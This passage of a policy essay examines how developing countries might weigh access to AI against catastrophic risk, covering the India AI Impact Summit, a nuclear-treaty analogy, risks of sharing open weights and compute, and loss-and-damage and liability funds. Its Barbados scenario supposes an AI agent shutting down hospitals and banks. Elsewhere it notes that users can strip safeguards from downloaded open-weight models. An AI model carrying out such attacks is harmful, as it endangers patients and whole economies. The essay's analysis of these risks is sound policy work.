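Indian officials do talk about risk. In *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*, George (2025) told the Security Council that AI standards should address risks and make the benefits accessible to all. At the UN's Geneva Dialogue, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, named human oversight and preventing misuse as basic principles, but he also wanted growth "without stifling innovation," according to The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse*.

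The conflict between access and restraint is sharper for India than for Pakistan, because India has far more of the engineers and data centers needed to build a frontier model. India can consistently object to the risks that American companies create if it claims only a right to train models under common safety rules. But if it claims a right to train anything its own government approves, it is claiming the same freedom to endanger others that the American government claims now.

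In February 2026 India hosted the fourth in a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain. *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), from the German research institute GIGA, notes that the summits' titles moved from "safety" to "action" and then "impact," reflecting a shift in the priorities of governments and companies. The first summit was a closed event about risks, while India's admitted 300,000 people, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

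Eighty-seven countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), as did the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Pakistan is not among the endorsers. The endorsers wanted more affordable access to AI and training for workers. On security, they recognized the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures." The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, which does not mention catastrophe or loss of control.

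The declaration is weak on access too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) had recommended a clause committing the signatories to open-weight models, shared datasets and responsible licensing, modelled on India's public payment system, which made digital payments widely available. The endorsers instead took note of a voluntary charter and said that open-source applications could help "where appropriate." Leaving out the danger made the declaration easier to sign, but developing countries got no firm promise of access.

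One session in Delhi did connect the two subjects. Ministers and safety experts discussed how developing economies could shape safety standards together instead of remaining "rule-takers," according to *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, a blog post from India's National e-Governance Division. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports that Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, wanted investment in testing and compatible standards. Malaysia's minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described a Southeast Asian network for AI safety and stressed the need for agencies that can enforce rules. The panel also raised the idea of an international center to respond to incidents.

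Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor, called for a slowdown. He blamed a "cut-throat race" between the leading companies and said investors could no longer do much to influence them. The ministers' proposals would help a country whether or not development slows, so they are easier for governments to support than a slowdown.

### The nuclear bargain

Governments have traded restraint for technology before. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they were to get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognized nuclear powers promised to negotiate toward disarmament.

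Several researchers want something similar for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes institutions modeled on the nuclear ones. It notes that AI misuse in the Global South might threaten rich countries, which gives those countries a selfish reason to share benefits in exchange for safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI technology could persuade states far from the frontier to join a treaty. It also discusses having certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, which Dar would probably call gatekeeping.

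Many developing countries think the nuclear powers broke their side of the bargain. More than half a century later, the world still has about 12,000 nuclear warheads. Peaceful technology also became harder to get. In 1974 India, which had refused to join the treaty, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened their rules, including for countries that had kept their promises. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which got access to civilian technology while keeping its weapons and staying outside the treaty. Frustration over slow disarmament helped lead 122 countries, most of them developing, to vote for a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017.

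The bargain partly succeeded. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many experts feared in the 1960s. The number of warheads has fallen from a peak of about 70,000, though mostly because of agreements between Washington and Moscow. Many poor countries have received help with cancer treatment and other peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

Pakistan's history supports both sides of the argument. It never joined the treaty, and it has long resented the exception for India. But in the 1970s a Pakistani engineer, A.Q. Khan, took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A model's weights are a computer file, so they would be much easier than centrifuges for a network like Khan's to move.

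Many countries that joined the nuclear treaty could eventually have built a bomb, so they gave up something valuable. In an AI bargain, most developing countries would have less to offer because they have no frontier AI program to give up. They could refuse to host untested training runs and agree to guard any powerful models they receive, but the United States and China would have to be persuaded to exercise most of the restraint and also to supply the technology. The nuclear powers' promise to disarm had no deadline, so developing countries would be wise to ask for deadlines this time, and for some of the technology in advance.

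### What each form of sharing adds to the risk

Sumaya Nur Adan, who had helped write the 2023 paper on the influence of bystander countries, later led a larger group at Oxford that tried to combine access with safety. Their *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety." It covers redistributing economic gains, transferring technology with capacity-building, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The last two aims conflict only if the technology is itself dangerous, so it matters a lot what companies and governments share.

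The table gives rough ratings for five forms of sharing, drawing largely on Dennis and Manning's analysis.

| What a country receives | Benefit | Control over the technology | Added catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | High if the sums are large | None | Very low |
| Use of finished services | High where people are online | Little | Low if the provider monitors use |
| Model weights | High for local languages and offline use | A lot | Low for weaker models, possibly high at the frontier |
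| Computing power | Moderate, and only with skilled staff | Some | Low in small amounts, high at frontier scale |
| Training | Slow but lasting | Some | Very low |

Money is the safest form of sharing because a government can spend it on malaria nets as easily as on AI. It could come from aid, a levy on company profits, or a public fund that buys shares in AI companies and pays dividends to poor countries. The fund's advantage is that its value would tend to rise as AI became more powerful, just when countries such as the Philippines might be losing export income, though it would also give them a stake in AI companies' growth. But rich governments have a poor record of giving. Only five of 31 met the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

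Finished AI services such as ChatGPT can reach people quickly, and the main obstacle is price. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix does, though some customers in rich countries would disguise their location to get the lower price. A company that hosts its own model can also watch for misuse and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous.

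The same control leaves users dependent on the company. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), by T7, a network of think tanks that advises the G7, suggests binding access rights and continuity clauses. A contract could, for example, let a company cut off a criminal immediately but require a year's notice before cutting off a health ministry. That would remove much of the dependence while keeping most of the control's safety benefit.

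Open weights give a country much more independence. The South Centre wants governments to promote open-source AI because it suits local languages and avoids reliance on a single supplier. A hospital can run a downloaded model without a reliable internet connection and without sending patients' records abroad.

Nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, explain that users can strip out the safeguards and pass on the altered version, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. Even further training on ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected model but cannot make anyone install it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open models to set lower warning levels than developers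 of closed models do.

The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models and so has an interest in keeping them legal. It discusses misuse openly but leaves out loss of control, because its contributors found no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. That may understate the risk of open release, since a company can switch off a hosted model that starts behaving dangerously but has no way to switch off thousands of downloaded copies.

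The most dangerous open models are also the least useful to poor countries. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run, so the worry is mostly that well-resourced groups will misuse them. A rural clinic in Malawi can't run them either, and needs a small model that understands Chichewa and works on a cheap computer. Developing countries could therefore accept limits on releasing frontier weights and still get most of what they need from smaller models, although Indian or Brazilian companies that want to compete with OpenAI would lose more.

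The risk of sharing computing power depends mostly on the amount. Even on recent chips, the 1.5 million chip-hours that Italy helped arrange for African innovators could perform only a few percent of the 10²⁶ calculations at which Stauffacher's proposed safety rules would begin, so sharing on that scale poses little danger. A center large enough to train a frontier model would need the same safety rules as one in California. Cloud computing is easier to supervise than a gift of chips, because the provider can check what kind of work customers are doing and cut off access.

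Training people adds almost no catastrophic risk, and training them to test models could reduce it. But countries have difficulty keeping the people they train. Dennis and Manning cite a report that only about a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still working there in 2022. Unless there are good jobs at home, a scholarship program can supply engineers to the companies whose dominance it was meant to reduce.

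Any of these forms can come with conditions. A supplier might forbid a country to develop competing models or require it to use the supplier's cloud services. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. Requiring a recipient to guard a powerful model's weights protects everyone, but requiring it to buy only American or only Chinese chips mainly protects the seller.

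### Whether people in developing countries object

In most surveys, people in developing countries are more hopeful about AI than people in rich ones. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 47 countries for a 2025 report and found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

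The pattern has large exceptions, and region seems to matter at least as much as income. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, 49% of people in Latin America expected AI to mostly harm rather than mostly help people over the next twenty years, slightly more than the 47% in North America, while in East Asia only 11% did. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that about half of adults in both Brazil and the United States were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea.

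These results are evidence against the claim that people in the Global South oppose AI. A campaign to stop all AI development would probably be unpopular in Indonesia, and Nigeria's refusal to lead with the risks may well reflect what many Nigerians want.

But people can be hopeful about AI without consenting to its risks. These surveys asked about AI products or AI in general, and did not ask whether people would accept a chance of human extinction in return for the benefits. Many people also know little about AI. Pew found that only 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about it, compared with about half of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its samples in poorer countries tend to be more urban and educated than the general population.

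People can also want both AI and someone to control it. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 70% of respondents across all the countries thought AI needed regulation. This fits Dar's position quite well. A better survey would ask Kenyans and Americans what benefits, if any, would make a specific risk of catastrophe, say 3%, worth taking. No large survey appears to have asked this in low-income countries.

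### Shorter lives and the case for speed

Some people may have good reason to accept more risk than others. Nick Bostrom argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that, for people alive today, building superintelligence is like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because they will all die eventually and superintelligence might cure aging and disease. In his models, giving extra weight to the worst-off strengthens the case for building it sooner. By this reasoning, Nigerians, whose life expectancy is about 54, have more to gain from speed than Norwegians, who can expect to live to about 83.

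Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, around 30% of them in Nigeria. If AI could end malaria, a five-year delay would cost about 3 million lives, or 0.04% of the world's population. Counting only malaria, the delay would be worthwhile for the world if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. For Nigerians alone, the delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.4 points. A Nigerian government could therefore reasonably reject a delay that a Norwegian one accepted, even if both governments agreed about the danger.

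However, life expectancy at birth is a misleading guide to who should be in a hurry for AI's benefits. It is low in Nigeria partly because so many small children die. The median Nigerian is about 18 and can expect to live roughly another 45 years, while the median Japanese person is about 49 and can expect roughly another 36. The typical Nigerian has more years to lose in a catastrophe, and if the main benefit of AI is a cure for aging, older people in Japan have less time to wait for it.

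Nigerian children who will die of malaria this year have the most urgent claim, but they need bed nets or vaccines, which already exist. Many other people could benefit from existing AI tutors and diagnostic tools that have not reached them. Unless new models turn out to be as powerful as Bostrom hopes, a government that wants to save lives soon would do better to ask for faster delivery of what already exists than for faster training of frontier models.

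## Whether a loss and damage fund could work for AI

A government that accepts some risk from AI in return for its benefits still needs to know who will pay if something goes wrong. Small island states raised the same question about climate change in 1991, and it took them more than thirty years to get a fund for loss and damage, meaning harm that countries did not or could not avoid. The fund can help a country without deciding who was to blame, which would be useful for AI, but it has very little money.

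### How the islands got their fund

In 1991 Vanuatu, speaking for the Alliance of Small Island States, proposed an international insurance pool to compensate low-lying countries for losses from sea level rise. Industrialized countries would fund it, with half of the contributions based on national income and half on carbon dioxide emissions. The alliance borrowed the formula from a 1963 nuclear treaty, under which governments share the cost of an accident according to their income and reactor capacity. Industrialized countries rejected the idea, and the 1992 climate convention mentions insurance only in passing.

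In November 2013, days after Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines, governments meeting in Warsaw created the Warsaw International Mechanism. It gathers knowledge and coordinates help but has no money to distribute. Two years later, loss and damage got its own article in the Paris Agreement, though developed countries kept it out of their climate finance obligations, according to Climate Funds Update (2026).

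Developed countries dropped their opposition to a loss and damage fund in 2022, after floods affected 33 million people in Pakistan, which was chairing the G77 that year. Governments agreed at the climate conference in Egypt to create the fund. A 24-member committee spent a year designing it, and the next conference, in Dubai, adopted the design on its first day.

### Why rich countries excluded liability

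Governments adopted the Paris Agreement with a decision stating that its article on loss and damage "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation." The United States insisted on this. John Kerry, then the secretary of state, said that Congress would never accept an agreement that created a legal remedy. The United States has produced about a quarter of all the carbon dioxide ever emitted from fossil fuels. Developing-country members of the loss and damage fund's board put economic damage from climate change at about $395 billion in 2025, according to Scoop's *Developing Countries Decry "Problematic" Loss And Damage Finance Gap*. A court that charged the United States for its share of emissions could therefore have billed it nearly $100 billion a year.

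The clause covers only one article, and the International Court of Justice has since held that a state may owe reparation for climate harm under general international law. But governments repeated the principle when they set up the fund, which is based on cooperation rather than liability.

American officials would probably want the same clause for AI. Their case would be weaker, because there is no large bill for past damage. A liability rule adopted now would apply to future accidents, and companies could reduce what they owe by being careful. But the possible cost of a future accident has no obvious upper limit, which would worry a finance ministry just as much.

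### How the fund works

A 26-member board governs the fund. Fourteen members come from developing countries, including two from small island states and two from the least developed countries. The World Bank holds the money and hosts the staff for at least four years. Developed countries had argued that this would get the fund running faster. But in July 2026, ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* noted that the fund had not yet paid any money to affected communities, and blamed much of the delay on the arrangements with the Bank.

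All contributions to the loss and damage fund are voluntary. Down To Earth's *Global loss and damage fund may dry up by 2027* counts 27 contributors. The United States pledged $17.5 million in 2023, about five cents per American, and left the board in 2025. The United Arab Emirates, which counts as a developing country in climate talks, pledged $100 million. Its pledge is a useful precedent for China, which might pay into an AI fund if it could do so without taking on the duties of a developed country.

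The fund is meant for developing countries that are particularly vulnerable to climate change, according to UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*. In practice, any developing country can apply. The World Bank must let all of them get money directly as a condition of its role, according to SLYCAN Trust's *Sixth meeting of the Board of the Fund*. In the start-up phase, a government can ask for a grant of $5 million to $20 million. It can take the money into its own budget or work through an organization that already meets the standards of a development bank or another climate fund, UNFCCC (2025) reports.

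To receive money from the loss and damage fund, a government has to write a proposal, which the fund's staff assess and the board decides on. A storm of a certain strength does not trigger a payment by itself.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pledged by April 2026 | $822 million |
| Available in early July 2026 | $474 million |
| Set aside for the first grants | $342 million |
| Requested by governments | $2.8 billion |
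| Estimated economic damage in 2025 | $395 billion |

At that rate of damage, the total governments have pledged would cover about 18 hours. Climate Funds Update cites a higher estimate of need, $447 billion to $894 billion a year by 2030. Campaigners want the fund to receive at least $50 billion a year from 2027 and $400 billion a year by 2035.

Some of the pledged money may never arrive. *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026) reports that in July governments had not signed agreements for $197 million of their pledges, and had signed agreements for another $128 million but not paid it. Richard Sherman, a South African board member, warned against "spending what we actually don't have." He had reason to worry because Britain had just halved its pledge to a different climate fund.

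The money set aside for grants would cover about an eighth of the 176 requests. The first four to be ready came from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, but Hong (2026) reported in *LOSS AND DAMAGE FUND BOARD MEETING REVEALS FRICTION OVER WORLD BANK ROLE* that the board put them off in July. The board is due to consider an initial package at a meeting that starts on December 15, 2026.

Nepal got a decision sooner. On August 26, 2026, a flood in the Trisuli Valley killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,000 missing. Nepal asked for help five days later, according to IANS's *Loss and Damage Fund approves US$20 million for Nepal's flood-hit communities* (2026). On October 22, the fund's board held an extraordinary meeting and set aside $20 million for Nepal and $1.6 million for administration. This was the fund's first funding decision, but according to CNA's *UN climate disaster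 fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* (2026), the money still needed final approval. Rebuilding will cost about $4.7 billion, so the grant would pay for 0.4% of it.

### Trying the design on AI

The climate fund avoids the hardest problem in climate law, because a government need not show whose emissions caused its loss. The government must still connect the loss to climate change, and even that link can be disputed. Awale reports in *Not the best climate for climate finance* that some people blamed Nepal's flood on geological causes and its high death toll on recent building along the river. An adviser to the group of least developed countries replied that scientists had strongly linked the flood to warming.

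Cause would be harder to prove for AI than for climate change. Climate scientists can use models to estimate how much more likely warming made a flood, but there is no similar method for a cyberattack. Investigators would have to work out whether an AI agent or a person broke in, and whether the attackers would have succeeded without AI. Friedman Levy, Pajaro Velasquez and colleagues (2024), in a report for the UN's Internet Governance Forum, add that harm can come from the people who supply the data, build the model, deploy it or use it, which makes the original flaw hard to find.

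An AI fund could avoid all this by paying for any severe cyberattack, whatever part AI played. Such a fund would be much easier to run, but it would cost more, and companies would object to paying for attacks that had nothing to do with them.

The definition of harm affects the cost even more. The climate fund covers sudden disasters and slow changes such as sea-level rise, and it counts lost lives and cultures as well as lost property. If an AI fund were as broad, the Philippines could claim for a gradual loss of call-center work. Losing half of that industry would cost $19 billion a year, 23 times the total governments have pledged to the climate fund. A workable AI fund would have to start with sudden harm, such as an attack or a runaway agent, but this would leave out the economic harm that worries many developing countries most.

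Eligibility would need new rules. China is a developing country under the climate convention, so copying the climate rule would let it claim for damage done by a Chinese model. Governments could exclude countries whose companies train frontier AI. An income test would be a mistake, because the World Bank classes Barbados as a high-income country, and one attack could still cripple it. A test that compares the loss with the size of the country's economy would be better.

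The climate fund is also far too slow. Nepal waited 57 days after the flood for the board to set money aside, but a hospital that cannot open its patients' records needs help within hours. At the climate conference in Türkiye in November, the Philippines and the Arab countries wanted the fund to develop rapid payments. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that the European Union called this "micro-managing" and that the final text mentions the idea only indirectly.

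Since 2007, Caribbean governments have bought insurance from a regional facility that pays when a measurement, such as wind speed, passes an agreed level. This method is faster because nobody has to inspect the damage first. After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, the facility paid the country about $71 million for the wind damage within about two weeks.

For AI, payments could be based on how many hours a country's hospitals or payment systems were down. An independent body would have to monitor these systems. Otherwise, a government could collect money for an outage caused by its own poor maintenance. Some payments would still be too large or too small, since a short outage on payday can do more harm than a long one over a holiday.

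### A claim by Barbados

Suppose an AI agent shuts down the public hospital in Barbados for a month and the country's banks for two weeks. When criminals disabled Ireland's health service in 2021, the direct cost was about €100 million in a country of five million people. At the same cost per person, the total for Barbados would be about $6 million.

The outage at the banks would cost more. Barbados produces roughly $20 million of goods and services a day. If the outage cut this by a fifth for two weeks, the country would lose $56 million, bringing the total to $62 million. That does not count patients who would die because doctors could not see their records.

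Under rules like the climate fund's, the government would make the claim. The banks and the patients' families could not apply directly, so they would depend on the government to pass the money on, or on their own insurance and lawsuits.

The government would have to show that AI was involved. If the agent ran on an American company's servers, the company's records might settle the matter, but Barbados has little power to make the company search them quickly. Even Australia waited nearly three months to hear from OpenAI about its break-in. If the attackers had downloaded an open model and run it on their own machines, no company would have records of what it did.

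Under the climate fund's $20 million limit, Barbados would recover about a third of its loss. If the agent had exploited a flaw in software used by thirty similar states, their combined losses would be almost $1.9 billion, more than five times what the climate fund has set aside for grants. The board would have to choose among the states. Antigua and Barbuda's board member, Ruleta Camacho-Thomas, said in July that such choices already meant "trading off on people's lives."

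### What liability treaties can add

Several older treaties make a specific party pay for damage. The nuclear liability conventions hold the company that runs a reactor liable for an accident even if it did nothing wrong, so victims only have to show that the accident caused their loss. The company must carry insurance, and normally the courts of only one country hear the claims. In exchange, governments can usually cap what the company owes.

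The caps have often been far too low. The Vienna Convention of 1963 let governments set a cap of $5 million. A revision in 1997 raised the minimum to about $400 million, and a group of mostly western European countries now provides up to €1.5 billion, including public money. Japan set no cap, but it required the company that ran the Fukushima plant to arrange only ¥120 billion of cover. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much, and the company could pay it only with the government's help.

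The United States has a scheme for nuclear accidents that would suit AI better. Each reactor's owner buys $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to about $16 billion in total. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had to pay part of the cost of a rival's disaster, they would have a good reason to watch one another's safety.

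Under oil-spill treaties, a tanker's owner pays first, up to a limit. An international fund then covers further claims, up to a total of about $280 million, or about $1 billion for countries that have joined an additional scheme. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea provide the money. The fund can pay even when nobody knows which tanker spilled the oil, as long as it evidently came from one. An AI fund could likewise pay when investigators were confident that an AI agent had carried out an attack but could not identify the model.

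The oil funds can also be too small to cover the damage. The tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, and Spanish courts later put the damage at about €1.5 billion, but the fund's limit was €171.5 million.

A 1972 treaty on objects launched into space goes furthest. It requires a country to pay, without any cap, for harm on the ground caused by rockets and satellites launched from its territory, even if a private company launched them and nobody was careless. In 1978 a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid 3 million Canadian dollars, half what Canada had asked for.

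The United States and China both belong to the space treaty. The American government has therefore already accepted unlimited liability for one technology that private companies operate. It may have done so because falling rockets seldom hurt anyone, and debris is easier to trace than a computer program.

The table applies each scheme to the $62 million loss in Barbados.

| Rules modeled on | What Barbados would have to show | Who would pay | Likely limit |
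|---|---|---|---|
| Climate fund | AI was involved | Governments that volunteer | $20 million |
| Caribbean insurance | Its systems were down for long enough | An insurance pool it had paid into | The cover it bought |
| Oil-spill fund | The harm came from an AI agent, even an unknown one | AI companies together | About $280 million |
| Nuclear conventions | A particular company's model caused the loss | That company and its insurer | About $400 million or more |
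| Space treaty | The model came from a particular country | That country's government | None |

Any of the last three could cover the whole loss, but they would need the consent of the United States and China, or at least of the countries where AI companies do business. The Soviet Union belonged to no nuclear liability convention in 1986, and it paid nothing to the European farmers whose land Chernobyl contaminated.

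Friedman Levy and colleagues recommend a global task force to develop common principles on AI liability. They worry, among other things, that companies will move to countries with lenient laws of the kind Argentina's president has offered them. The task force would help decide who is responsible, but it would not hold any money. The UN's proposed capacity fund would pay for training and computing power rather than for harm.

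### Where the money could come from

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of any extremely large profits. In one version, a company would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of the world's economic output, 1% of any profits between that level and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10% of world output, and half of anything above that. With world output at about $120 trillion, a company with $100 billion in annual profits would owe nothing. One with $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion a year, over 200 times the total pledged to the climate fund.

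The promise costs a company almost nothing when it signs, which makes signing easier. But the company would pay only if it became extremely rich, and the attack on Barbados could happen long before that. A company that caused a disaster might also go bankrupt. Or it might later get out of its promise, as OpenAI did when it removed the cap on its investors' returns.

Governments could instead require AI companies to buy insurance before they release a frontier model. Insurers would want to inspect a company's safety measures and would charge more if the measures were poor, so the company would pay for some of its risk in advance. But insurers dislike losses that hit many customers at once. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, some refused to pay large claims, arguing that the attack was an act of war. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related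 losses from ordinary business policies.

A levy on computing would raise money immediately. A 0.1% levy on what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 would raise about $750 million, nearly as much as governments have pledged to the climate fund since it began. But a flat levy would charge careful and reckless companies at the same rate, and the American government would probably have to collect it. Taiwan could in theory tax the chips that TSMC makes, but it depends on the United States for protection.

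A small levy combined with shared liability for larger accidents seems the most promising of these. The levy would let the fund pay Barbados within days, and the companies would repay the fund if investigators later traced the attack to one of their models.

### Harm that money cannot repair

No fund can compensate anyone after human extinction, and many survivable disasters would also be too expensive for a fund to cover. The International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid would cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024, and an engineered disease could be worse. Even the $171 billion from a company with $2 trillion in profits would cover little more than 1% of the loss from Covid. A fund cannot do much about the events that worry people most, but it is useful for harm on the scale of the attack on Barbados, perhaps up to a disaster that hits several countries.

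One response is to make companies pay before a disaster happens. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a company's AI causes a small accident, a court should add damages for the much larger disaster the company had risked. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a small accident and a 1 in 1 million chance of killing a million people. If the court values each life at $10 million, the larger disaster would cost $10 trillion, and a 1 in 1 million chance of it has an expected cost of $10 million. Because the small accident has only a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the court would have to add $1 billion to the damages for it to charge the company $10 million on average.

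The method gives companies a reason to avoid disasters that would leave nobody able to sue. But it depends on probabilities that experts disagree about, and on a small accident happening first. It also fails when the risk is high, because no company or government could pay for the expected loss. With a 3% chance of extinction, and each life valued at only $1 million, that loss would be about $250 trillion, twice what the world produces in a year. If the estimate is even roughly right, the only sensible response is to stop or change the activity until the risk is much lower.

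Paying the people at risk would not make them any safer, unless the payments were large enough to make companies more careful.

A duty to prevent the harm addresses extinction more directly than a fund does, because a government can enforce it before anything happens by requiring tests, inspecting data centers and refusing permission for a training run. The duty would do little for Barbados if the state responsible for enforcing it did not believe in the danger, so other countries would need a way to check that the state was enforcing it.

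The fund could also pay for some prevention. If $5 million spent on backups and trained staff would have cut the bank outage in Barbados from two weeks to two days, it would have saved the country about $48 million. Countries could ask for this money now without proving that anyone had harmed them.

AI companies might offer to pay into a fund in exchange for a cap on their liability or for lighter safety rules. Developing countries should be careful about accepting. The nuclear industry got liability caps, but its reactors still need both a license and insurance.
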